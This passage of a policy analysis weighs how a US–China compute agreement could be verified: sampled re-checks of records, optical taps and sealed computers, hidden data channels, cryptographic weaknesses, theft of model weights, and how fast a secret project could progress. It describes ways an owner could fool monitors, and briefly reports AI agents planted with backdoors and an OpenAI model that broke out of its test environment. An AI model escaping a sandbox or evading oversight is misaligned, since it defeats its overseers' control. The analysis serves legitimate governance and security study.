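| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of drawing at least one forbidden record depends almost entirely on f × n, the number of forbidden records that inspectors can expect to draw. When that number is 3, the chance is about 95%. Large violations are therefore easy to catch with very sparse checks.

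Cankaya considers a data centre with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day using a small model. The checks use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that shows an answer is correct without revealing the data behind it. Each proof takes one chip about 13 minutes, so 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. A day without a failure would still give 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

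That share amounts to 4.8 million requests a day, or the work of about 56 chips. A smaller violation might go undetected on any one day, but inspectors would draw a new sample every day. Over a year, they would have a 95% chance of catching a violation that used less than a fifth of one chip's capacity.

These figures depend on how finely the records divide the work. If a training run appeared as 50 large records and inspectors re-checked 1% of records, they would catch it only about 40% of the time. They would almost certainly catch the same run if it were split into 5,000 smaller records.

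The calculation also assumes that a re-check always detects a violation. If it does so with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. In the example with 3,000 records, a d of 20% would reduce the chance of detection from 95% to 45%. A cheating owner would look for a kind of violation that the software never detects, and could rehearse in secret on a copy of the system until it found one. With d at zero, inspectors would catch nothing however many records they drew. Stored records offer some protection, because inspectors can run them again years later with better software, and the owner has to guess what that software will detect.

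The formula does not cover work that leaves no record. The Oxford gateway monitors the data that enter and leave a cluster, so it could stop an owner from getting forbidden results out, but it cannot monitor the calculations inside. Inspectors could check that the declared jobs account for the chips' capacity. They could also fill the chips' unused memory with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice. A chip that had overwritten the data with an undeclared model could not return the requested pieces in time.

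Some proposals would instead restrict how much data servers can exchange. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* found that these limits may slow some kinds of training less than hoped, although its author later judged stronger checks feasible.

### What the designs assume and what engineers have tested

| | Cankaya and colleagues' gateway | Cankaya's full system |
|---|---|---|
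| Hardware | Each side uses processors it trusts, and both can inspect the simple optical parts | The same, with separate sealed computers for the owner, the inspectors and a third party |
| Physical access | Guards ensure that the gateway is the only way in or out, but the design does not say how | Inspectors continuously watch the perimeter, visitors, cables and stray signals, and examine parts at random |
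| Repeatable computation | The design leaves re-running to others, but depends on it to close the largest gap | Essential: the owner must log the model, hardware, software and grouping of jobs |
| Built and tested | A software simulation, with no hardware version yet | Separate components and early experiments, with no complete system |

Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 and then adding another 0.4 gives 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. AI chips round much more finely, but they process customers' requests in groups that vary from moment to moment, which can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny differences occasionally lead the model to choose a different word.

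If inspectors excuse small mismatches, an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving customers at full speed and that the owner controls all the answers. The other channels they expect to remain in the gateway are far smaller; faked hardware failures, for example, could carry only about a kilobit a day.

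Engineers have made progress in making model outputs repeatable. Cankaya has written an emulator that exactly reproduces the rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters, although it is a slow proof of concept. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a frontier model's output repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. If other developers can do the same, inspectors will have much less reason to tolerate mismatches.

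The physical requirements may be harder to meet. Cankaya expects that for the foreseeable future people will have to guard the monitoring equipment, because seals and cameras alone can't be relied on against a capable state. MIRI's plan to rely more on automated checks at military sites looks weak, since those checks may be trustworthy only in a building that inspectors can watch continuously.

Many of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that strips hidden messages from network traffic. But the Oxford simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. The Oxford researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device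 in a few months, and they want specialists in computer and physical security to attack it.

The Oxford paper also focuses on models that serve customers. Monitoring a training run would require a guarded perimeter around the whole training cluster, or taps on its much faster internal links. Amodo, which is running a pilot monitoring system, is still investigating whether simple optical taps work at those speeds. A limit on training would therefore need monitoring methods that engineers have tested less.

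### Hardware that neither side trusts

A monitoring device has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other. Inspectors worry that the owner has tampered with it to hide forbidden work, and the owner worries that the inspectors will use it to spy. Examining the device may not reveal sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts, and that the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust, but by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

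Both designs led by Cankaya therefore avoid shared processors. A piece of fused glass splits the light in an optical fibre so each side receives the same signal. The inspectors' processor calculates the fingerprints, and the owner checks a copy of its output to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The owner's equipment then passes the fingerprints on at regular intervals, which removes any message hidden in their timing. The inspectors also get a copy of that signal, so they would notice if the owner had changed it. The only parts the two sides need to inspect together are the glass and other simple optical parts.

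To defeat this arrangement, an owner would have to make the inspectors' processor produce false fingerprints that passed every later check. Simply disabling the processor would alert the inspectors, because the fingerprints would stop arriving. The sealed computers are more vulnerable to tampering, since they run complicated software. Cankaya would have each party supply its own sealed computer and would release a verdict only if all the computers produced the same one. This helps only if the computers have different weaknesses, so they should share as few parts and as little code as possible.

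The sealed room also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because computers under a rival's control handle model weights and customers' data there. Leaking even a few bits could matter. Cankaya would guard the room more strictly than the rest of the site, which is practical because the room might hold only three racks of equipment.

Distrust of foreign hardware already affects the chip trade. On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeated the denial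 and opposed proposals to build remote controls into chips.

The regulator acted about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. China was promoting its own chip industry, so trade policy may have played a part. But Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. A system for counting chips might need those same functions.

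The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, was still before Congress in November 2026. Its cosponsor Bill Foster said that Nvidia representatives had privately called the bill's tracking measures feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The industry association Nvidia belongs to had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If Foster is right, tracking could be available sooner than the industry suggests. Chinese officials might take his statement as support for their accusation, but it shows only that Nvidia could add tracking, not that the chips it has already sold have it.

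Americans have reasons to distrust Chinese technology too. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. Separate devices that both governments can examine would probably be easier to accept than a feature inside a chip that one country designed.

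### If the cryptography fails

Monitoring depends on cryptography. Hash functions have to prevent an owner from replacing the real data with innocent data that has the same fingerprint. Digital signatures show which device sent a message, such as a chip's report of its location, and encryption protects data on its way to inspectors. If one government could secretly break any of these, it could forge evidence or read its rival's secrets.

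On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so better programming would not remove them. The companies named no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaws affect any particular monitoring design. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

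They also said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These newer methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

A new monitoring system could use post-quantum signatures and encryption from the start, but fingerprints would still need an ordinary hash function. One of the NIST standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from hash functions, so a severe break in them would probably have affected it. This gives some indirect reassurance, but only partial, because SLH-DSA does not need every property that a fingerprint needs.

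The episode also shows a drawback of very simple monitoring devices. Cankaya prefers taps that nobody can reprogram, because they give an attacker little to exploit. But if the hash function in such a tap became unsafe, technicians would have to replace hardware at every site while both governments watched. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. A tap could record two fingerprints made with unrelated hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. Its makers could also put the hashing circuit in a part that is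 easy to replace.

Old records need protection as well. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they may be able to read later. Cankaya's system limits this danger by not letting confidential data leave the facility, even in encrypted form. An owner who learned to forge old fingerprints could also replace the data behind a record made years earlier. To prevent this, inspectors would have to fingerprint the stored records again with a sound method before anyone could exploit the weakness.

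One government may also learn of a weakness long before the other. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about theirs first and consulted it on what to disclose. If a compute agreement had been in force, Washington might have known about a flaw in equipment that Beijing still trusted. The parties could promise to share such discoveries, but their intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

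### What a thief gains from model weights

Stealing a model's weights could save a secret project years of computing. At the speed MIRI assumed when setting its thresholds, 10,000 H100s would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. A project that stole a model trained on that scale could start using it the same day. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so a project with 10,000 could run several hundred copies. Even a cluster small enough to escape registration under MIRI's draft could hold one copy.

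The project could also adapt the model to its own purposes, using far less computing power than the original training, or use it for AI research. It would not automatically get the developer's data, methods or staff, so it might struggle to build a successor. Its copy would also fall behind if the declared sites kept improving their models, as they would under Plan A, so the project would have reason to steal each new version.

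A government can order one of its own companies to hand over a copy of a model, and security against foreign spies would not prevent this. Inspectors would have to notice the weights leaving the site.

Model weights are easier to keep from leaking over a network because they are so large. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second and about 250 years at a kilobit per second. Cankaya thinks that keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely. At one kilobit per second, sending the weights would take too long to be practical, but a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would get out in 80 seconds. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

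### How secure the data centres are now

Recent assessments suggest that leading American developers could not reliably keep out a determined state. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year on a 2025 report and visited a data centre with former special forces personnel. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the firm learned of an attack in which thieves stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data centre. It doesn't specify whether they took model weights.

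Gladstone also warned that a sabotage attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, partly because replacement parts come mostly from China and can take years to arrive. A former OpenAI researcher told the firm about two weaknesses that could have allowed the theft of weights, one of which had gone unfixed for months after someone reported it. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Outsiders cannot check much of this because the public version of the report leaves out the technical details.

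A newer assessment reaches a similar conclusion. People familiar with security reviews told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

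China may not try to steal every poorly secured model. Lohn describes its motives as mixed, since it blocks American AI services at home, worries about hidden triggers in foreign models and encourages companies to use domestic technology. But Lohn thinks the motive to steal is growing as leading models become useful for hacking and their developers withhold them from the public. A compute agreement would strengthen that motive further by making it harder for a state to train such a model itself.

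AI may also help the thieves. Lohn reports that a Chinese attacker combined about twenty AI models to attack real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the models could keep trying different ones until one worked, which weakens a defence made of several imperfect layers. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their weak points, and Lohn thinks it is unclear which side will benefit more. Lohn recommends mandatory security standards for large AI developers, because existing US state laws set only general requirements.

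A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of collecting billions of words and word fragments from American models for this purpose since at least late 2024. The agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost. A secret project could also benefit if declared sites sold access to their models without checking who was buying. Physical security would not prevent this, because the sites would be sending the answers to paying customers.

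AI systems could act as insiders at a declared site. Developers increasingly let AI agents write software and run computer systems, which may give the agents access to model weights or monitoring records. An agent could misuse that access because someone planted a hidden trigger during its training, and Lohn says planting one can take as few as 250 documents. It could also misuse the access while pursuing a goal in a way its developers did not intend. Perrigo describes an OpenAI model that could not retrieve a piece of text because a test was faulty. The model found a weakness in the computer it was running on, broke out of the test environment and retrieved the text. Owners can limit an agent's access, require human approval for important changes and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. Taps with fixed circuits also help, because no agent can reprogram them, but the sealed computers that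 interpret their records run ordinary software, and some of the inspectors reading those records may also be AI models.

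## How far a secret project could get

A secret data centre is dangerous only if the people running it can build forbidden AI before someone stops them. The AI Futures Project judges such an effort by whether it reaches TED-AI, the group's term for AI that is better than the best human experts at practically every mental task. A system that good could do AI research itself, so superintelligence might soon follow.

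A rough measure of a project's progress is its effective compute, which is the number of chips it has multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A project that halves the computing it needs for a given result gains as much as one that doubles its chips. A secret project can't easily get more chips and loses some every year, so its growth has to come mainly from better methods. It can find these through its own experiments, which take chips away from training, or learn them from published research, recruits and stolen models.

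### What the Plan A team estimates

In an online discussion of Plan A, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would develop AI that surpasses human experts before 2040 without being detected. Even after a very competent diversion, the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese secret project, the AI Futures Project assumes the project has computing power equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and developers use roughly half of that for AI research and development.

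The factor of 30 could be the ratio between 500,000 H100e and a single laboratory's 15 million. It could also be the ratio between the largest likely diversion, about 3 million H100e, and the 100 million that all developers together use for research. The first reading fits the dates in the branch better.

Of these figures, only the 10% is a model's output. The 200 million is a forecast, and the 500,000 is an assumption for one branch. The most important input is a judgement about how much research slows when researchers have fewer chips. In a post on further work for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the team's best guess is that with a tenth of the research compute, the last stage of progress to superintelligence would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now.

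The 10% also combines the chance that the project succeeds in time with the chance that nobody finds it first. If a project needs a decade and faces a 10% chance of discovery each year, it has about a 35% chance of staying hidden, so a combined 10% would mean that it has about a 29% chance of succeeding technically. If the yearly chance of discovery is 20%, the project has only an 11% chance of staying hidden, and a combined 10% would mean that technical success was almost certain. Governments should worry more about finding the project in the first case and more about slowing it down in the second.

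The estimate assumes that a state starts a secret project. If the chance of that were 50%, the overall risk would be 5%. The team also expects detection to improve during the 2030s, through reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can examine private records without revealing them. A slow project would therefore face a growing risk of detection each year.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading laboratory, on the day the deal begins, would need ten times its effective compute to build AI that surpasses experts. A secret project with a thirtieth of the laboratory's chips would need 300 times its own effective compute. If each year its methods improve by a factor of g and a tenth of its chips fail, its effective compute is multiplied by 0.9g a year. It would then need ln 300 ÷ ln(0.9g) years to build such AI.

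Estimates of g vary widely. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined a slow case in which a secret project with 100,000 chips improved its methods 10- to 100-fold over a decade while the rest of the world had stopped. That is a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 a year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three in MIRI's draft agreement, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. At the fast end, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum post, estimates 20 after weighing other evidence, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

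| Yearly improvement in methods | A thirtieth of the laboratory's chips | A tenth of its chips | A thirtieth of its chips, and a target ten times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 4.6 years | 8.1 years |
| 20-fold | 2.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

The rate of improvement in methods matters far more than anything else in the table. Tripling the chips shortens the slow project by less than four years, while moving from slow to medium progress shortens it by 13 years. The tenfold requirement is an invented figure, but even a target ten times harder adds less than two and a half years at the medium rate.

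The table treats the rate of improvement as independent of the number of chips, although developers need chips to test new ideas. A project with few chips would probably belong in the first row if it had to discover everything itself, and lower down if it could copy good methods from outside.

### Why one year's work might take fourteen

One commenter was baffled by how slowly the scenario's secret project advances. Without a deal, the race leads to superintelligence in 2031, so the leaders are about a year away when the deal takes full effect in 2030. Yet the commenter read the deal branch as implying that the secret project needs until about 2043 to build AI that surpasses experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has far less of it.

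The team estimates that every tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower. At that rate, a thirtyfold cut would make it about 14 times slower (6 raised to the power log₁₀ 30 is about 14), so one year of work would take 14 years and end in 2044. The same calculation for the 80% interval gives 6 to 22 years, so the project could finish as early as 2036.

The result is also sensitive to the size of the project. The team's median estimate for a diversion, before any later detection, is 1.5 million H100e. If the factor of 30 does compare 500,000 H100e with a single laboratory, a project with 1.5 million would have a tenth of the laboratory's compute and would need six years instead of 14. *Introducing Plan A* is more reassuring. It says that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the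 sixfold estimate if the comparison is with a single laboratory.

Some evidence suggests that progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures ability by "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model can complete. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper also compares models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope. This supports the theoretical model's account of training, but it doesn't test whether researchers with few chips would also discover fewer methods.

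In another reply, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that secret projects also become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has taken over programming at the leading companies. The scenario's deal begins about a year before that point. A state that hid its chips after that point would also have AI systems able to do much of the research, so it would need fewer scientists and could make better use of its chips.

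Under Plan A, the AI models that companies may legally sell eventually match the most gifted humans, and a secret project would want to use them. The team expects that monitoring how customers use the models will make this very difficult. That seems reasonable for large, obvious research tasks but less convincing for small requests that look like ordinary programming, especially since the team asks for better ways to limit what a rival can learn by training on a model's answers.

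### Publishing the research

Plan A would make almost all AI research public, a policy it calls total research transparency. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defended the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret, and even the company's own researchers could not view the weights.

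The METR researcher had recently helped assess the risks at several AI companies and found the existing process frustrating. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. If the research were public, outsiders could notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about. Engineers at rival companies, who would have both the expertise and the motive, could also report a violation as soon as they saw it.

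The AI Futures Project accepts that a secret project could read everything too, but argues that companies would spend less on looking for better methods if competitors could copy them immediately. Progress would then come mostly from adding chips, which a secret project cannot do. The team would also like to steer research towards methods that work only at very large scale. Other advances, such as huge collections of training exercises or software written for particular hardware, are hard to copy for practical reasons.

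The argument that incentives would slow research is weak. Companies might still gain from being first, and many researchers want to publish, which Google DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to allow in order to attract them. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project found this point compelling when an interviewer raised it, and agreed that slowing research would depend mostly on regulation.

Regulators might struggle with that task. One commenter imagined an Indian company releasing a slightly smarter model with a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce its methods. In this scenario, European and American companies have copied the technique by the time American officials open talks with the Indian regulator, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The commenter doubted that such rules could slow progress more than twofold and had more faith in controls on chips and factories.

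Even halving the pace of progress would help a great deal. Progress would fall from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold (the square root of three), and the secret project in the worked example would need almost 13 years instead of 5.7.

Publishing AI research probably helps safety researchers more than it helps a state as capable as China. A government able to hide hundreds of thousands of chips could learn many important new methods anyway, because a short description of a method is easy to steal. Safety researchers cannot send spies into companies, and they need the failed experiments and training details that a short description leaves out. Publication helps small groups with no intelligence service more than it helps such a state. These groups pose little risk while building dangerous AI takes hundreds of thousands of chips, but much more once it takes a few hundred.

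Total transparency would also be hard to achieve. The METR researcher acknowledges that it would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China. The researcher expects governments to settle for audits by outside organisations. Audits would give a secret project less to copy than total transparency would, but they would make it harder for outsiders to spot dangerous research.

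### A sudden leap in efficiency

The worked example assumes that methods improve steadily. A single discovery that made training 300 times more efficient would let the secret project finish almost at once.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks such a discovery is likely to come from people who test ideas on small models and publish the results. Once they had worked out the new approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to train superintelligence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post made a similar point by comparing chips with human brains. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do, then 1.5 million hidden chips have the raw computing power of more than a million brains, but the project lacks an equally efficient method. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, but the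 comparison suggests that a large improvement is physically possible.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that there have been few sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use. People have long tried to imitate the brain without success, though advances in neuroscience could make it easier. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of past progress in methods depended on large amounts of compute.

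History is a reasonable guide, but even a small chance of such a leap would matter. A 1% chance each year would add up to almost 10% over a decade, which is as large as the team's whole estimate for a secret project reaching expert-surpassing AI undetected. The leap would also help every other group with enough chips, so finding the original secret project would no longer remove the danger.

Some critics would therefore restrict publication, as governments have long done for nuclear weapons and military radar. One commenter proposed giving advanced results only to researchers with security clearances, and placing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another objected that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient method and could each run it in secret. A member of the AI Futures Project added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public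 to judge the risks of AI. Restrictions could still keep a dangerous method from the many groups that have chips but no access to government secrets, so whether to restrict publication depends partly on whether governments or everyone else pose the greater danger.

### Running costs and training costs

AI is rapidly getting cheaper to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a September report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives a steeper example. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 750-fold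 reduction.

Roodman's figure of 13 does not belong in the worked example, because it measures the fall in the cost of running a finished model, and a secret project first has to train one. Part of that fall also comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, neither of which improves chips that a state has already hidden. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Counting only models that anyone can download and removing the effect of cheaper hardware left a fall of about threefold a year.

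Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, also reduces the computing power needed to run AI, but somebody has to train the original model first. A secret project can use distillation only to match models it has access to.

A model that needs less computing to train can need more to run. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* compares two Qwen models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better and needed roughly a tenth of the computing to train, but it needed more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

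For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that the price per unit of text had roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task had stopped falling because newer models used so much more text. Zhu measured prices across the market, whereas Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. A secret project would choose the cheapest way, so Roodman's trend is the better guide to what it would cost to run AI with abilities that already exist.

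### Catching up and going further

The forum post's estimate of 20-fold yearly progress is about training, but it measures how quickly developers catch up. For each level of ability, the author tracked how the smallest amount of training compute that reached that level fell over time, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

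These results are very uncertain, and rates for individual levels of ability ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments argued that the method exaggerates progress, because newer developers train their models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to running. The critic still agreed that a threefold rate was too low for catching up.

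Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's models. Under MIRI's halt, a secret project would soon have no leader to follow. Under Plan A, the declared sites would keep advancing until the mid-2030s, and the project could follow them quickly, perhaps at roughly the 20-fold rate, up to the level of the most gifted humans. Beyond that level, it would have to advance on its own and would progress much more slowly. Plan A's safeguards against model theft and distillation therefore matter most just before the pause, when the legal models are good enough to help with AI research.

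### Gains from running a model longer

A secret project can also get better results from a model it already has by giving it more time on each problem. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 50 on one index of ability when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. A rule that counts only training operations would not capture this gain, and Daley accepts this weakness in the warning-only proposal.

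The gain requires more computing power for each problem. At 13 H100s for each copy of a one-terabyte model, 500,000 H100s could run about 38,000 copies. If each copy spent 100 times as long on every problem, the project would solve only a hundredth as many in the same time. That would suit a state that wanted to design one weapon or find a few weaknesses in enemy computers, but not a project trying to do the work of a whole AI industry.

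The forum post treats running costs as mostly unimportant for catastrophic risks, and cites a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that costs still matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Both points apply to a secret project. It could develop many such attacks, but long AI research tasks would quickly take up all its chips.

Extra running time can also improve the next model. The project can let its current model try a problem many times, keep the answers that pass an automatic check and train the next model on them. This works well for mathematics and programming, but less well for deciding which research ideas are worth pursuing, because testing an idea still requires experiments, which take chips.

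Hidden chips also fall behind declared ones faster at running models than their H100-equivalents suggest. H100-equivalents measure raw computing power, but running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, after three years an unchanging hidden stock would have about 6% of its original share of raw computing power, but only 1% of its original share of the capacity to run agents.

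### When thresholds stop working

How long a fixed limit lasts depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train today and an agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴. That safety margin, a factor of 1,000, would last 17 years if methods improved 1.5-fold a year, about six years if they improved threefold and a little over two if they improved 20-fold. To keep the same margin at the threefold rate, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more ordinary research under the rules.

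The same process makes hidden sites harder to find, because a project needs fewer chips. The table continues the worked example, assuming that a leading laboratory has 15 million H100e and that expert-surpassing AI would take ten times as many, 150 million, with the methods available when the deal begins.

| Size at which chips become hard to track | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
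| 10,000 H100e, near the limit for recognising a site from above | 24 years | 8.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100e, which can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital | 29 years | 11 years | 4.0 years |
| 16 H100e, MIRI's limit for registration | 40 years | 15 years | 5.4 years |

These dates are for training an AI from scratch to surpass experts. Training would become feasible at each size sooner for weaker but still dangerous models, and for anyone who started from a stolen or publicly available model. Running a finished model becomes impossible to track even earlier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best downloadable models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were no more than about a year behind the leading models.

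A contributor to Plan A's scenario prefers the version of the plan that limits chips instead of methods, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Having fewer chips would slow experiments almost everywhere. But methods would still improve, and any chips already hidden would make up a larger share of the world's total.

*Introducing Plan A* accepts that counting chips will work only for a limited time. Once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, rival states can no longer verify a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. Stopping progress before then could require measures that look authoritarian, or slower economic growth overall. The essay therefore says the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. At the threefold rate, Plan A's ten years would end before training fits into 16 H100e but slightly after it fits into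 a site too small for satellites to recognise. At the 20-fold rate, even the smallest limit in the table would fail by 2036.

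## Disputed evidence, punishment and deterrence

Suppose American analysts notice an unexplained building in China with enough power and cooling for 100,000 AI chips. It might hold a secret project or an ordinary factory. Under a compute agreement, China would first have a chance to explain the building. If the explanation was unconvincing, inspectors would visit, someone would judge what they found, and the other parties would decide on a penalty.

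### From suspicion to verdict

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues set deadlines for the first of these steps. The United States would send its concern to China and to the Executive Council. China would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an answer. The drafters chose a shorter deadline because AI develops quickly, and they think it may need to be shorter still.

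If the answer didn't settle the matter, Washington could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, China would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, so the technical body would keep lists of acceptable people ready.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council governs by unanimous consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The procedure is therefore weakest where it needs the Council's consent, and it would probably work better against a third country than against either of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, but no state asked for one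 in the convention's first 25 years.

A veto would not end the dispute, because a separate article lets any member act on "credible evidence" without waiting for a verdict. In a dispute between the United States and China, the Council would mainly give each side time to show its evidence before the other acted alone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly states that the dispute process is meant to "minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". The term covers measures to stop forbidden AI work, up to military attack.

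### Catching a project before it finishes

At the speed MIRI assumes for its thresholds, 100,000 H100s would take about 116 days to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If analysts became suspicious on day 60, seven weeks of the run would remain even if the inspected state took its full five days to answer and another day to open the site. If they became suspicious on day 100, the same delays would leave the Council only ten days to reach a decision before the run ended. The draft's article on inspections sets no deadline for that decision.

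Inspectors might be too late even if they arrived before the run ended. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a project that had to stop on day 110 would keep a nearly finished model. The project could also send a copy elsewhere during the 24 hours' notice. Sending a one-terabyte model over a gigabit link takes less than a tenth of that time, and searching cars at the gate would not prevent it.

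Once a copy of the model is somewhere else, destroying the data centre delays the project's next model but does nothing about the existing one. Inspectors would have to find the chips running it, and 13 H100s can hold a copy. To catch a training run before the model is copied elsewhere, Daley wants declared sites to produce records throughout training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance. These records would not help with an undeclared building, where the first evidence may come from a satellite or an informant late in the run.

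### When cheating pays

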